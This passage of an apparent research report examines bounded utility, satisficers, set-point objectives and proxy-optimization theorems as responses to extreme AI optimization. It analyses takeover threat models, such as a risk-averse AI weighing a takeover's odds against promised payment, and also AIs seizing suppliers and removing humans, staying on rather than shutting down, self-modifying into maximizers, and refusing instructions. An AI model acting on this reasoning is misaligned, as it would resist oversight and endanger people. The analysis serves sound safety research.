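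Unlike Savage's axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's do not imply that utility is bounded. The Stanford Encyclopedia claims they do, because continuity excludes any outcome of infinite value. Continuity does exclude such outcomes, but utility can be finite for every outcome and still have no upper limit. The number of paperclips is one example, and ranking gambles by its expected value satisfies the axioms for all gambles with finitely many prizes. To get a bound, we would have to extend the axioms to gambles like the St. Petersburg game and add some form of dominance. *Utility need not be bounded* warns that it is circular to prefer Savage's axioms because they imply a bound, unless we have an independent reason to want one.

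It isn't clear that an agent can assign low enough probabilities to extreme prizes. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson have pointed out that if there is any nonzero probability that someone can really offer the St. Petersburg game, every option that might lead to it has infinite expected utility. Christiano thinks a realistic agent with unbounded utility should assign some probability to meeting such a gamble. One commenter adds that priors favouring simple hypotheses have this difficulty built in, because a short computer program can describe a St. Petersburg game for any computable unbounded utility function.

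Even if the reply succeeds, it concerns the agent's beliefs and leaves its preferences unchanged. An agent whose utility is the number of clips may think huge piles very improbable, but it will still give up 10 certain clips if someone convinces it that it will get a 1% chance of 1,001 in exchange. Boundedness is therefore a property of preferences over gambles, and it determines whether some odds are so long that no prize would make the agent give up a certain gain.

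An agent can also refuse long shots by ignoring small probabilities. In 1777 the Comte de Buffon proposed ignoring probabilities of 1 in 10,000 or less, arguing that a healthy man of 56 ignores the similar chance of dying within a day. But mixing two gambles can push a probability below the threshold and reverse a preference, which Christiano finds more bizarre than accepting a ceiling.

### Maximizing a probability

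Refusing long shots doesn't make an agent easy to satisfy. A theorem of Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, helps to explain why. Let U be a bounded utility that rises with the prize, rescaled so that it runs from 0 to 1. A function of this kind can also serve as the distribution function of a random target V, which means that U(x) is the probability that V is no greater than x. If the prize X is uncertain and independent of V, averaging over X gives

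E[U(X)] = Pr(X ≥ V).

So an agent with bounded utility behaves as if it were maximizing its chance of reaching a target it doesn't know in advance.

| Bounded utility | Equivalent target |
| --- | --- |
| n/(n + 10) | Random, with even chances of being above or below 10 and a 1% chance of exceeding 990 |
| min(n, 9)/9 | Random, with all values between 0 and 9 equally likely |
| 1 if n is at least 100, otherwise 0 | Always 100 |
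| 1 − exp(−0.01w), for w dollars | Random, with an exponential distribution averaging $100 |

This description doesn't depend on the coordinates used for outcomes. If we replace every number of clips with its logarithm, for both the prize and the target, the prize reaches the target in exactly the same cases. An unbounded utility can't be described this way, because a probability can't exceed 1.

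Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that the target might represent what the agent would get by opting out, or a minimum it is unsure about, though they find none of their interpretations completely convincing. The equation holds under any interpretation, and it implies that a bounded agent can always gain from more certainty unless it is already sure to reach the target. This is why the agent with the order for 100 paperclips spent its whole budget when resources were free. It spent the budget on making an almost certain result more certain, whereas an agent that counts clips would spend it on making more clips.

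### Satisficers

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. In Armstrong's 2011 post, each paperclip has a utility of 1 and the threshold is 9. A 90% chance of ten clips meets that threshold, so the agent has no need to keep recounting them.

Satisficing is easy to confuse with maximizing a utility that stops rising at the threshold c. The satisficer accepts any plan for which E[u] is at least c, while the maximizer looks for the plan with the highest E[min(u, c)]. In terms of the earlier distinction, the satisficer transforms after averaging and the maximizer transforms before it. With c = 9, the two agents assess three plans as follows.

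| Plan | E[u] | Acceptable to the satisficer | E[min(u, 9)] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% chance of 10 clips | 9 | Yes | 8.1 |
| 99.9999% chance of 10 clips | 9.99999 | Yes | 8.999991 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ clips | 10 | Yes | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

The satisficer can choose any of these plans, including the absurd long shot, which comes from a commenter on Armstrong's post. The agent that maximizes the capped utility treats the long shot as worthless and chooses the 99.9999% plan, even if that plan uses up everything within reach, as long as nothing else counts against it.

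Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to modify itself would tend to become a maximizer. A maximizer of the same utility function u would get at least as much expected u in the satisficer's place, unless other agents punished it for being a maximizer. If the satisficer has found a complicated plan that reaches its threshold, it could also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer carry out the plan, which might be easier.

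This shows that a satisficer would find becoming a maximizer acceptable, but not that it would prefer to become one. If it already expects to reach its threshold, it has no reason to prefer the change. Its choice then depends on details the definition leaves open, such as the order in which it considers acceptable plans. Armstrong's conclusion follows if the agent considers easy plans first and self-modification is easy, but a different search order could lead to a different choice.

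Sometimes, though, a satisficer has to turn itself into a maximizer. One commenter imagines a game show that starts with a coin toss. If the agent loses, it gets 8 clips. If it wins, the host offers it 9 clips, and 10 if it turns down the 9. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 would accept the 9, so its expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below its threshold. A maximizer would hold out for 10 and expect 9, so the satisficer must become one before the game begins. It wouldn't need to if it could commit in advance to refusing the 9 clips, because then it would also expect 9.

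The argument doesn't apply to an agent that maximizes E[min(u, 9)]. That agent is already a maximizer, and by its own standard it would be a mistake to hand control to a maximizer of u, which might take the long shot.

Satisficers also tend to seek power, as maximizers do, for instance by keeping options open and staying alive. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) study decision rules that range from optimal to random. They call a rule retargetable, roughly, if changing its objective can redirect it to other outcomes, and they find that retargetability is sufficient to produce this tendency.

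A small example shows how this can happen without much optimization. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to outcome A, or stay on, which lets it choose between B and C. Give the three outcomes utilities of 0, 5 and 10, in each of the six possible orders. A satisficer with a threshold of 5 picks at random between the two outcomes that qualify. It always stays on in the two orders that give A a utility of 0, and half the time in the other four, so its average probability of staying on is 2/3. A maximizer's average is also 2/3, because B or C is best in four of the six orders. Staying on is more common because it leads to more outcomes, and a ceiling on utility doesn't change that.

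Turner concludes that expected-utility procedures are dangerous because they are so easy to direct at the wrong target, not because agents maximize too hard. But counting over all possible objectives doesn't show which ones training will produce. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that such theorems don't support the claims about power-seeking that arguments for existential risk from AI rely on.

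### Objectives with a set point

Another response to Armstrong's problem is to penalize clips above the target, so that becoming a maximizer of clips is no longer attractive. Roland Pihlakas develops a similar idea in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. A homeostatic objective has a set point, a target value for some quantity, and the agent loses utility for having too much of it as well as too little. With several quantities, a simple version is

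−Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ*)²,

where xᵢ is the amount of quantity i, xᵢ* is its set point and wᵢ is its weight.

Pihlakas expects this to produce moderate behaviour for several reasons. The agent can rest once every quantity is close to its set point. It can't compensate for neglecting one need by overfulfilling another, just as eating twice as much doesn't make up for having nothing to drink. And since people may change the set points, it gains little from planning far ahead or resisting new instructions.

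Pihlakas also argues that such goals are safe partly because they are bounded. We can test this by changing the value scale while keeping the set point fixed. Suppose the agent controls the temperature of a room, the set point is 20 °C, and d is the distance from the set point in degrees. The objective −d² never exceeds 0, while −log d ranks all temperatures in the same order but grows without limit as the temperature approaches 20 °C.

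| Distance from the set point, d | −d² | −log d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −100 | −2.3 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.01 | 2.3 |
| 0.001 | −0.000001 | 6.9 |

Neither objective gives the agent a reason to heat the room to 1,000 °C. This depends only on the order of the outcomes, so it stays true under any increasing transformation of the value scale. But the two objectives lead to different choices between gambles. Given a choice between being 1 degree off for certain and a coin toss between 0.001 degrees and 10, an agent that maximizes expected −d² chooses certainty, which has an expected value of −1 compared with about −50 for the toss. An agent that maximizes expected −log d prefers the toss, which has an expected value of 2.3 compared with 0 for certainty. Like any other agent with unbounded utility, the second agent takes long shots, in this case for precision. It would even accept a 99%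 chance of being 10 degrees off if the other 1% brought the room within 10⁻⁹⁹ degrees of the set point.

The two objectives also lead the agent to put in different amounts of effort. Suppose r units of effort bring the temperature within exp(−r) degrees of the set point, and each unit subtracts 0.01 from the agent's score. With −d², the agent stops after about 2.65 units, when the temperature is 0.07 degrees off. With −log d, it never stops. Both objectives have a set point, so neither makes the agent want an endless quantity, but only −d² has a ceiling, which limits what the agent will risk or give up to get closer.

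Even with the bounded version, the agent pursues extra precision if nothing counts against it. Pihlakas recognizes a similar danger in safety measures, where an AI with too strong a constraint might devote the whole universe to verifying that it is safe, and proposes giving safety checks diminishing returns. That alone isn't enough, because even a small gain justifies a check that has no downside, but having several objectives helps. In the earlier example of the order for 100 paperclips, p = 1 − exp(−r). If resource use also has a set point of 5 units, an agent that maximizes p − 0.001(r − 5)² uses about 6.1 units. If the order becomes a thousand times as important, the agent uses about 11.3 units. Resource use stays limited because deviating from the set point now counts against the agent.

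The squared penalty has no upper limit, however, so tiny chances of disaster can still dominate the agent's choices. A one-in-a-million chance of being 10,000 degrees off counts as much as being 10 degrees off for certain. Pihlakas notes a related problem with objectives that the agent can't achieve without sacrificing everything else. The agent attends most to the quantity furthest from its set point, so it could spend all its effort on such an objective unless it can abandon it. Squaring also penalizes variance, even when the average is right.

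### Gambling on a takeover

The best case for a ceiling concerns AI systems that might try to seize power and could fail. If a failed takeover would cost an AI everything, the attempt is a gamble, and an AI with a low enough ceiling needs little compensation to decline it. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill build a proposal on this in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. They suggest training AIs to value resources according to

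u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α, which they set at 0.01 in their main example, determines how quickly extra money loses its value. Developers would then pay the AIs to cooperate.

Suppose the AI thinks a takeover would succeed with probability q, and that humans would honour a promised payment of x dollars with probability t. Failure or a broken promise leaves it with nothing. Success would bring so much that its utility is practically 1, so the expected utility of a takeover is q, while that of cooperating is t(1 − exp(−αx)). If t is greater than q, the AI cooperates when

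x > (1/α) · ln(t/(t − q)).

A risk-neutral AI, which maximizes its expected resources, would instead demand more than a fraction q/t of everything it could seize.

| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Chance that humans pay | Payment with α = 0.01 | Payment to a risk-neutral AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 51% | $2 | 2% of the universe |
| 50% | 51% | $394 | 98% of the universe |
| 50% | 90% | $82 | 56% of the universe |
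| 95% | 90% | No payment is enough | No payment is enough |

The $394 is Thornley and MacAskill's example. If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, that comes to about 10 cents a day.

They want a ceiling because, with risk aversion alone, a large enough prize could still tempt the AI to rebel. An AI with a utility of log(1 + w) is risk-averse, but it would give up a certain $500 for an even chance of anything above $251,000. With their function and α = 0.01, it would prefer the certain $500 to an even chance of any sum. The value of α matters as much as the ceiling. Dividing it by 10,000 leaves the ceiling at 1 but raises the $394 to about $3.94 million. If α is too high, the AI prefers petty theft to cooperation. At α = 0.1, it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

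The last row of the table shows the main limit of the proposal. If the AI is more confident of taking over than of being paid, a takeover is the safer option, so its preference for certainty works against its developers. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but expect less powerful AIs to come first, and expect that developers could pay those AIs to reveal their misalignment or do safety research. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that this would remove warning shots, since AIs would rebel only once nobody could stop them. The reply was that an AI revealing its misalignment for money would provide a similar warning without the damage.

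Another reader thought that training AIs to have diminishing marginal utility would also keep them from using up the world's resources to make sure they had finished a task. It would if the AI counted those resources as its own wealth. If they belonged to someone else, using them up would not lower the AI's utility, and it could still gain from being slightly more certain that the task was done.

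Like the squared penalty, the proposed function is bounded above but not below. Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI that cares only about human welfare and values it according to this function. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because of a tiny added risk of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent something worse. They think payments would reduce the problem, since the AI could use them to soften a catastrophe, but they advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare.

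They also ask whether reasoning would lead an AI to abandon such preferences. Armstrong's satisficer could do better by its own standard if it became a maximizer, but an agent that maximizes the expectation of 1 − exp(−αw), where w is its wealth, satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and has no such reason to change. If this agent would reject each of a set of independent bets, it would also reject the whole set, so repeating a bet doesn't make it more willing to accept. Its wealth doesn't affect which bets it accepts.

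Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can produce such preferences in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the function above with α = 0.01, and trained four open-weight models to behave as if they were always given the description. The models became substantially more risk-averse, even though their training included no menus of numerical gambles like those in the main tests. When the researchers changed the format of the decisions, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose the option the function ranks highest 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. On the two Gemma models, training on gambles did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down favourable bets in every test of whether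 it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

These choices were hypothetical, some with astronomical stakes, and models might behave differently given a real chance to take over. Without special training, models may be becoming less risk-averse. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sure number of tokens and a coin toss for 20 or nothing, which is worth 10 on average. GPT-4.1 was indifferent at 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.1 at 9.29, while GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral as far as the test could measure. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and Claude Opus 5.5 even more so, with very high rates of refusal. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only even odds, so their results can't show whether any of these models would reject a gamble with a low enough chance of winning, however large the prize.

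## When variables are pushed to extreme values

A ceiling on utility limits the gambles an agent will take, but people who worry about extreme optimization are usually concerned with the state of the world. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on Edge.org, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) considers a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system, he writes, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If we care about one of those variables, we may hate the result.

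An optimizer has no reason to move a variable that its objective ignores, unless moving it helps with something else. *Edge instantiation*, an article on the Alignment Forum, gives an example where moving one helps. Bill Hibbard suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, and Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. The size of a face isn't part of the objective, but smaller faces leave room for more of them.

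"Extreme" here means extremely small. If we describe the faces by how many fit into a square metre, the same outcome has an extremely large value.

### Corners of the feasible region

*If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* supports Russell's remark with the fundamental theorem of linear programming. The theorem concerns a linear objective, such as 3x + 2y, and a feasible region (the points that satisfy the constraints) with straight sides. If the region is bounded and includes its sides, at least one of the best points is a corner.

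Suppose a paperclip factory shares a reservoir of 10 million litres with a town. Let x be the water the factory uses and y the water left for the town, in millions of litres. Neither can be negative and x + y can't exceed 10, so the feasible region is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). If output is proportional to x, it is highest at (10, 0), where the town gets no water.

For a linear objective, some corner of the triangle always does at least as well as any other point. From a point inside the triangle, we can move in a direction that raises the objective until we hit a side. Along that side the objective changes at a constant rate, so in at least one of the two directions it doesn't fall, and we can follow that direction to a corner. If the rate is zero, all points on the side are equally good.

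The page on current AIs goes further and says that the theorem makes Russell's result certain for linear objectives. That is too strong, because a variable can have an intermediate value at a corner. Suppose half of the water the factory uses flows back, so that y can be at most 10 − x/2, and the pump works only while y is at least x/2. The corners are now (0, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 5). The factory again does best with x = 10, but the town keeps 5 million litres, halfway between the least and the most it could have. The town lost everything in the first version because it competed with the factory for every litre, but the theorem doesn't require that kind of competition.

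### Changing the coordinates

In linear programming, a corner is a feasible point that doesn't lie between two other feasible points. An affine change of coordinates, such as switching from litres to gallons or replacing y with x + y, keeps straight lines straight and keeps the order of points along them, so corners remain corners.

Other changes don't guarantee this. In the first reservoir example, let u = √x and v = √y. The triangle becomes a quarter of a disc, u² + v² ≤ 10, and its sloping side becomes an arc. Every point on the arc counts as a corner because it lies between no other feasible points. That includes (5, 5), which was halfway between two corners of the triangle. Linearity depends on the coordinates too. An agent that maximizes √x + √y has the linear objective u + v in the new coordinates, but its best point is (5, 5), in the middle of the triangle's sloping side.

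Whether a point is on the boundary depends less on the choice of coordinates. A feasible point is on the boundary if there are infeasible points as close to it as we like. This remains true under any change of coordinates that is continuous in both directions, because those infeasible points still get arbitrarily close to the feasible point in the new coordinates. The factory's optimum at (10, 0) therefore stays on the boundary under any such change in how we describe the water.

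But (5, 5) is also on the boundary, and so is any plan that uses up a budget, including a sensible one. *Edge instantiation* illustrates how little moving the boundary helps. An agent floods a workshop while filling a cauldron, so its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The optimum is then on a different part of the boundary, where the agent builds small agents that build further agents, and these flood the workshop.

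Size is the worst test of whether a value is extreme, because it depends on how we measure the variable. We can describe a machine's speed in clips per hour or in hours per clip. Both are ordinary measures, and when one is very large, the other is very small.

| Clips per hour, x | Hours per clip, 1/x | x/(1 + x) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

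As the machine speeds up, the first number grows without limit, the second approaches 0 and the third approaches 1. Whether a variable has an extremely large value therefore depends on the coordinates used. One could instead define extremeness by rarity, which this report discusses later. The page on current AIs is closer to that definition when it calls a superintelligence's options extreme compared with those in its training.

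### Compact sets and going to infinity

In all three columns, the speeds never settle at any finite value. To say this without mentioning size, we need the idea of a compact set.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth explains compactness intuitively: whichever way you walk in a compact set, you must eventually leave it. A disc with its rim is compact. The whole plane isn't, and neither is a disc without its rim, where you could walk towards the missing edge for ever in ever shorter steps. By the Heine-Borel theorem, a set of points in ordinary space is compact exactly when it is bounded and contains all its boundary points.

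Compactness doesn't depend on the coordinates, even though boundedness does. Under an equivalent definition that doesn't mention size, a set is compact if every infinite sequence of points in it has a subsequence that converges to a point in the set. A change of coordinates that is continuous in both directions preserves convergence, so it also preserves compactness.

A path "leaves every compact set" if, for each compact set of outcomes, the path eventually stays outside it. When the possible outcomes are all numbers x from 0 upwards, every compact set fits between 0 and some number M. A path therefore leaves every compact set exactly when, for every M, x eventually stays above M, which means that x goes to infinity. In the coordinate x/(1 + x), the outcomes run from 0 up to but not including 1, and the same paths leave every compact set, but they do so by approaching 1.

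A quantity can escape every compact set without becoming enormous. If outcomes can be any positive number but never 0, a quantity that shrinks towards 0 escapes, as does one that grows without bound. A quantity can also become enormous without escaping, because only an endless path can escape. A pile of 10⁵⁰ paperclips belongs to many compact sets, and if the universe has room for only finitely many paperclips, no pile ever escapes.

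Escape also disappears if we add end points to the range. Suppose we count "infinitely many clips" as an outcome and label it 1 in the coordinate x/(1 + x). The range from 0 to 1 is now compact, and the path that used to escape converges to an end point. Adding this outcome is artificial for clips, but for the order of 100 paperclips, whether the end point belongs in the range is a real question. As the agent spends more, the probability of success approaches 1 and the log-odds grow without limit. Whether the agent's path escapes depends on whether certain success is possible. That doesn't depend on the notation, though the question can be easy to miss on the log-odds scale, which has no finite number for certainty.

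### The theorem about omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes Russell's remark. It describes a state of the world by L numbers, called attributes, each of which matters to a human. The human's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The human gives a robot a proxy utility function that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The robot then changes the world gradually, bringing the proxy as close as possible to its highest feasible value.

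Their first theorem is that if the state settles down, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the robot couldn't have finished optimizing. The reservoir with the fussy pump doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, because the factory there needs some of the town's water to stay where it is.

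Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the floors are 0 and the proxy is revenue plus quality. Starting from a state with plenty of diversity and well-being, the robot might take this path:

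| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimizing the proxy raises utility at first but later lowers it. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the example, utility eventually fell below its starting level for every pair of attributes they put in the proxy.

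Their second theorem gives the condition under which the losses have no limit. The condition is that, for every number u, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a utility of at least u form a compact set. Optimization is u-costly if it eventually brings utility down to u or lower. The condition holds if and only if, for every u, every incomplete proxy and every attribute the proxy omits, optimization is u-costly once the floor of that attribute is low enough.

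The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) of the paper mentions a complaint that the conditions are not very transparent. A two-attribute example from Neth makes them easier to see. Utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Utility is highest when x and y are both about 3.32. Neither attribute can exceed log₂ 20, or about 4.32, so neither can be below u − 4.32 in a feasible state with a utility of at least u. These states therefore form a closed and bounded set, which is compact. As the theorem predicts, lowering the floor of y makes the outcome of maximizing x worse without limit.

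| Floor of y | Final x | Final utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. The robot again drives the omitted attribute, x, to its minimum, but each unit decrease in x allows a unit increase in y, which adds twice as much utility as the decrease removes. If the minimum of x is −10, utility ends at 20, and if it is −100, utility ends at 110. The compactness condition fails because the set of states with a utility of at least 1 is unbounded, extending towards lower x and higher y. Pushing an omitted variable to its extreme can therefore increase the principal's utility.

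### Which attributes count as omitted

The theorem holds up well if we relabel each attribute separately. In Neth's first example, let X = 2ˣ and Y = 2ʸ. The constraint becomes X + Y ≤ 20, an ordinary budget, and utility becomes log₂ X + log₂ Y. Each extra unit of x or y added the same utility but used up more of the budget than the last, whereas each extra unit of X or Y uses up the same amount of the budget but adds less utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the rate at which it raises U divided by the rate at which it raises C. Relabelling multiplies both rates by the same factor, so the sensitivity doesn't change.

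The new coordinates also make the unlimited losses look more familiar, because as y falls towards minus infinity, Y falls towards zero, like a resource running out. A floor of −10 for y is a floor of about 0.001 for Y, and a floor of −100 for y is a floor of about 10⁻³⁰ for Y.

Mixing the attributes, however, can break the model's assumptions. The pair (x, t), where t = x + y, describes the same states as (x, y), but a robot with the proxy x now omits t instead of y. Utility equals t, so it no longer rises with x when t is fixed. An instruction to leave the omitted attribute alone also changes meaning. If the robot must keep y constant, raising x increases utility, but if it must keep t constant, it has to lower y by as much as it raises x.

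The choice of coordinates can determine whether a proxy omits an attribute. The proxy x + 2y depends on both attributes, x and y, but if we describe states by a = x + 2y and y, it depends only on a. So "incomplete" has no definite meaning until something other than notation determines which quantities count as attributes. In the model, attributes are things a human always wants more of. The paper's supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), treats this direction of preference as a labelling choice, made without loss of generality. This works for pollution, which we can relabel as clean air, but not for room temperature, since people dislike a room that is too hot or too cold.

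A proxy that includes every attribute the human cares about can also do great harm. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies proxies that rise with each of these attributes but trade them off differently than the human does. It assumes that the set of feasible states is bounded. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. There is a proxy of this kind whose unlimited optimization is sure to bring human value down to η or less if and only if some state on the frontier has a human value of η or less.

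Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and the satisfaction of customers. For some proxies that rise with both, the best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely, even though no quantity goes to infinity. Relabelling each attribute with an increasing function preserves the frontier, but mixing the attributes does not. The same is true of the floors in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

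### Neth's objections to compactness

Neth thinks the compactness condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee that a proxy makes things worse. The theorem applies only if the floors are low enough, and they may not be. In the first example, with both floors at 0, the robot raises utility from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2), but lowers it from 6 to 4.25 if it starts at (3, 3).

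The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that is bounded below. If U never falls below m, every state has a utility of at least m, so the set that has to be compact is everything the resource constraint permits. The condition ignores the floors, so this set extends downwards without end and isn't compact. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + exp(−(x + y))), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states as before, and the proxy leads to the same bad state, but the condition fails. The condition therefore depends on the scale used for utility, although compactness doesn't depend on the coordinates used for outcomes.

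This second problem is easy to fix. Both utility functions agree about which states are at least as good as a given state s. The troublesome set appears only because the condition covers every number u, including numbers below any utility a state can have. We can instead require, for each state s, that the feasible states at least as good as s form a compact set. This condition still holds under every increasing transformation of utility. The argument from compactness works as before, and it now shows that for any state, however bad, optimizing the proxy leads to a state no better than that one once the floor is low enough. We lose the claim that utility falls without limit, which depended on the choice of utility scale.

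Neth prefers to drop compactness and use a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute starts above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. By Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, if the state converges, the robot will drive the attribute to its floor and so leave the human worse off than before. The condition correctly holds for a start at (3, 3) and fails for a start at (2, 2). Neth's everyday example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. The department may gain from making each paper a little less significant, but not from making all of them as insignificant as possible.

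Actual Balance depends only on the ranking of states, so any increasing transformation of utility preserves it, and it applies to both bounded and unbounded utilities. But it refers to the floor of an omitted attribute, so the attributes must be given in advance. It also concerns only where the process ends, and Neth points out that nothing in the model determines how soon the damage occurs.

### Danger at ordinary values

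Stuart Armstrong's *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* extends Russell's warning to AIs with ordinary targets, such as making an ordinary number of widgets. The danger is less obvious here than with an AI that wants as many widgets as possible, which has a clear reason to take over the world.

Suppose the target is 100 widgets a day and the AI loses utility equal to the squared distance from the target. Its expected utility is then

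−(average output − 100)² − variance.

A normal factory might average exactly 100 with a standard deviation of 5, which gives an expected utility of −25. If the AI could reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, it would raise expected utility to −0.01. Armstrong suggests that it might do this by building spare capacity, seizing control of its suppliers and removing any humans who could get in the way. Output would stay close to 100 throughout. Any utility that curves down from a peak at the target, not only a squared one, penalizes spread around it. A commenter adds that almost any goal gives an AI some reason to reduce variance, because a rival with other goals might take over first.

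In this story, a property of the gamble goes to an extreme, but the number of widgets does not. Which gamble has the lower variance also depends on the coordinates. An even chance of 1 or 3 widgets has a variance of 1, and an even chance of 100 or 104 has a variance of 4. If we count in natural logarithms, the variances are about 0.30 and 0.0004, so the second gamble has the lower variance. Zero variance stays zero in any coordinates because the outcome is certain, although a certain outcome can be infinitely far away by the Fisher metric, which is discussed later.

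Armstrong's AI still does unusual things to the rest of the world, but in an example from Cross and colleagues, every variable takes an ordinary value. Two trains approach a junction with two switches, and an agent can send each train straight on or make it turn. People score the outcome 0.9 if both go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn, because then they crash. The agent's scores are the same except that it gives the crash a 1. It therefore prefers that both trains turn, even though turning is an ordinary setting for either switch.

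Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for worlds described by n numbers between 0 and 1, with continuous human and agent value functions that also run from 0 to 1. Suppose training ensures only a small probability that the two functions differ by more than a small amount. However small that probability and that amount are, some agent meets the condition but values the worst state for humans above all others. They construct such an agent by adding a thin spike to the human value function at its lowest point, which may be in the middle of every variable's range. They concede that such a function isn't natural and that they have shown only that it exists, not that training is likely to produce it.

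Training mostly doesn't drive the parameters of neural networks to extreme values, so some critics reject Russell's remark as a guide to modern AI. In one mathematical idealization, where the network becomes wider and wider, the average change in a parameter during training even shrinks to zero. But parameters that aren't extreme can still produce extreme outcomes. If a million parameters each move by 0.001, the network has moved a distance of 1 in parameter space, and its behaviour may have changed a great deal. In many networks we can also multiply the weights and biases of one layer by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10 without affecting any output, so we can't tell much about a network's behaviour from the size of a weight alone.

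The critics argue more convincingly that hard optimization during training doesn't establish that the resulting network pursues any proxy. Developers optimized GPT-3 very hard to predict text, but it doesn't act to make its predictions more accurate. For example, if it can choose what to train on, it doesn't pick the text that is easiest to predict. Theorems about an agent that maximizes a proxy apply to a trained network only if the network pursues one.

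## Measuring extremity by how rare an outcome is

A fast machine has a large value in clips per hour and a small one in hours per clip, but it is equally unusual in both units. If one machine in a thousand makes at least 900 clips per hour, then the same one in a thousand needs at most 1/900 of an hour per clip. So we could call a value extreme when it is improbable, however large or small the number is.

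### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this idea into a measure of optimization in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a post from 2008. The measure needs a ranking of outcomes and a default distribution, meaning the probabilities of outcomes if the optimizer does not act. The optimization power of an outcome x, in bits, is

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the probability under the default. Each extra bit halves that probability. MacDermott and Oldenziel (2023), who review the idea in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, give the example of achieving the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the score is −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. Someone drawing outcomes at random from the default would need four tries on average to do as well, and about a thousand tries to match a score of 10 bits.

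An increasing transformation of the value scale does not change the score, because it preserves the order of outcomes and therefore which ones count as "at least as good". A pile of n clips gets the same number of bits whether an agent counts the clips or uses the capped score n/(n + 10). Relabelling the outcomes does not change the score either, as long as each outcome keeps its default probability.

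The ranking of outcomes can't be based on the result. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of 2⁻³⁰, so if we decide afterwards that the goal was exactly the sequence we got, every sequence scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky proposes that attributing a goal should shorten the total description of what happened, including the description of the goal. Calling the sequence itself the goal saves nothing, because describing the goal then takes as long as describing the sequence.

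The score also depends on what we rank outcomes by. Suppose the order for 100 paperclips had a 1% chance of being filled by default. Filling it scores 6.6 bits, whether the agent spent 5 units of resources or 20. If we rank outcomes by spending instead, and the default probability of spending at least 20 units is one in a million, then spending 20 units scores 20 bits. People were worried about this agent's spending, which its own ranking ignores. To apply the measure to Russell's neglected variables, we have to rank outcomes by those variables rather than by the agent's objective.

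### Where the choice of coordinates returns

Suppose output x can be anything from 1 to 1,000 clips per hour and more is better. If we know nothing about what would happen by default, we might treat all values of x as equally likely, but that distribution is not uniform in log x or 1/x.

| Output achieved | Default uniform in x | Default uniform in log x | Default uniform in 1/x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
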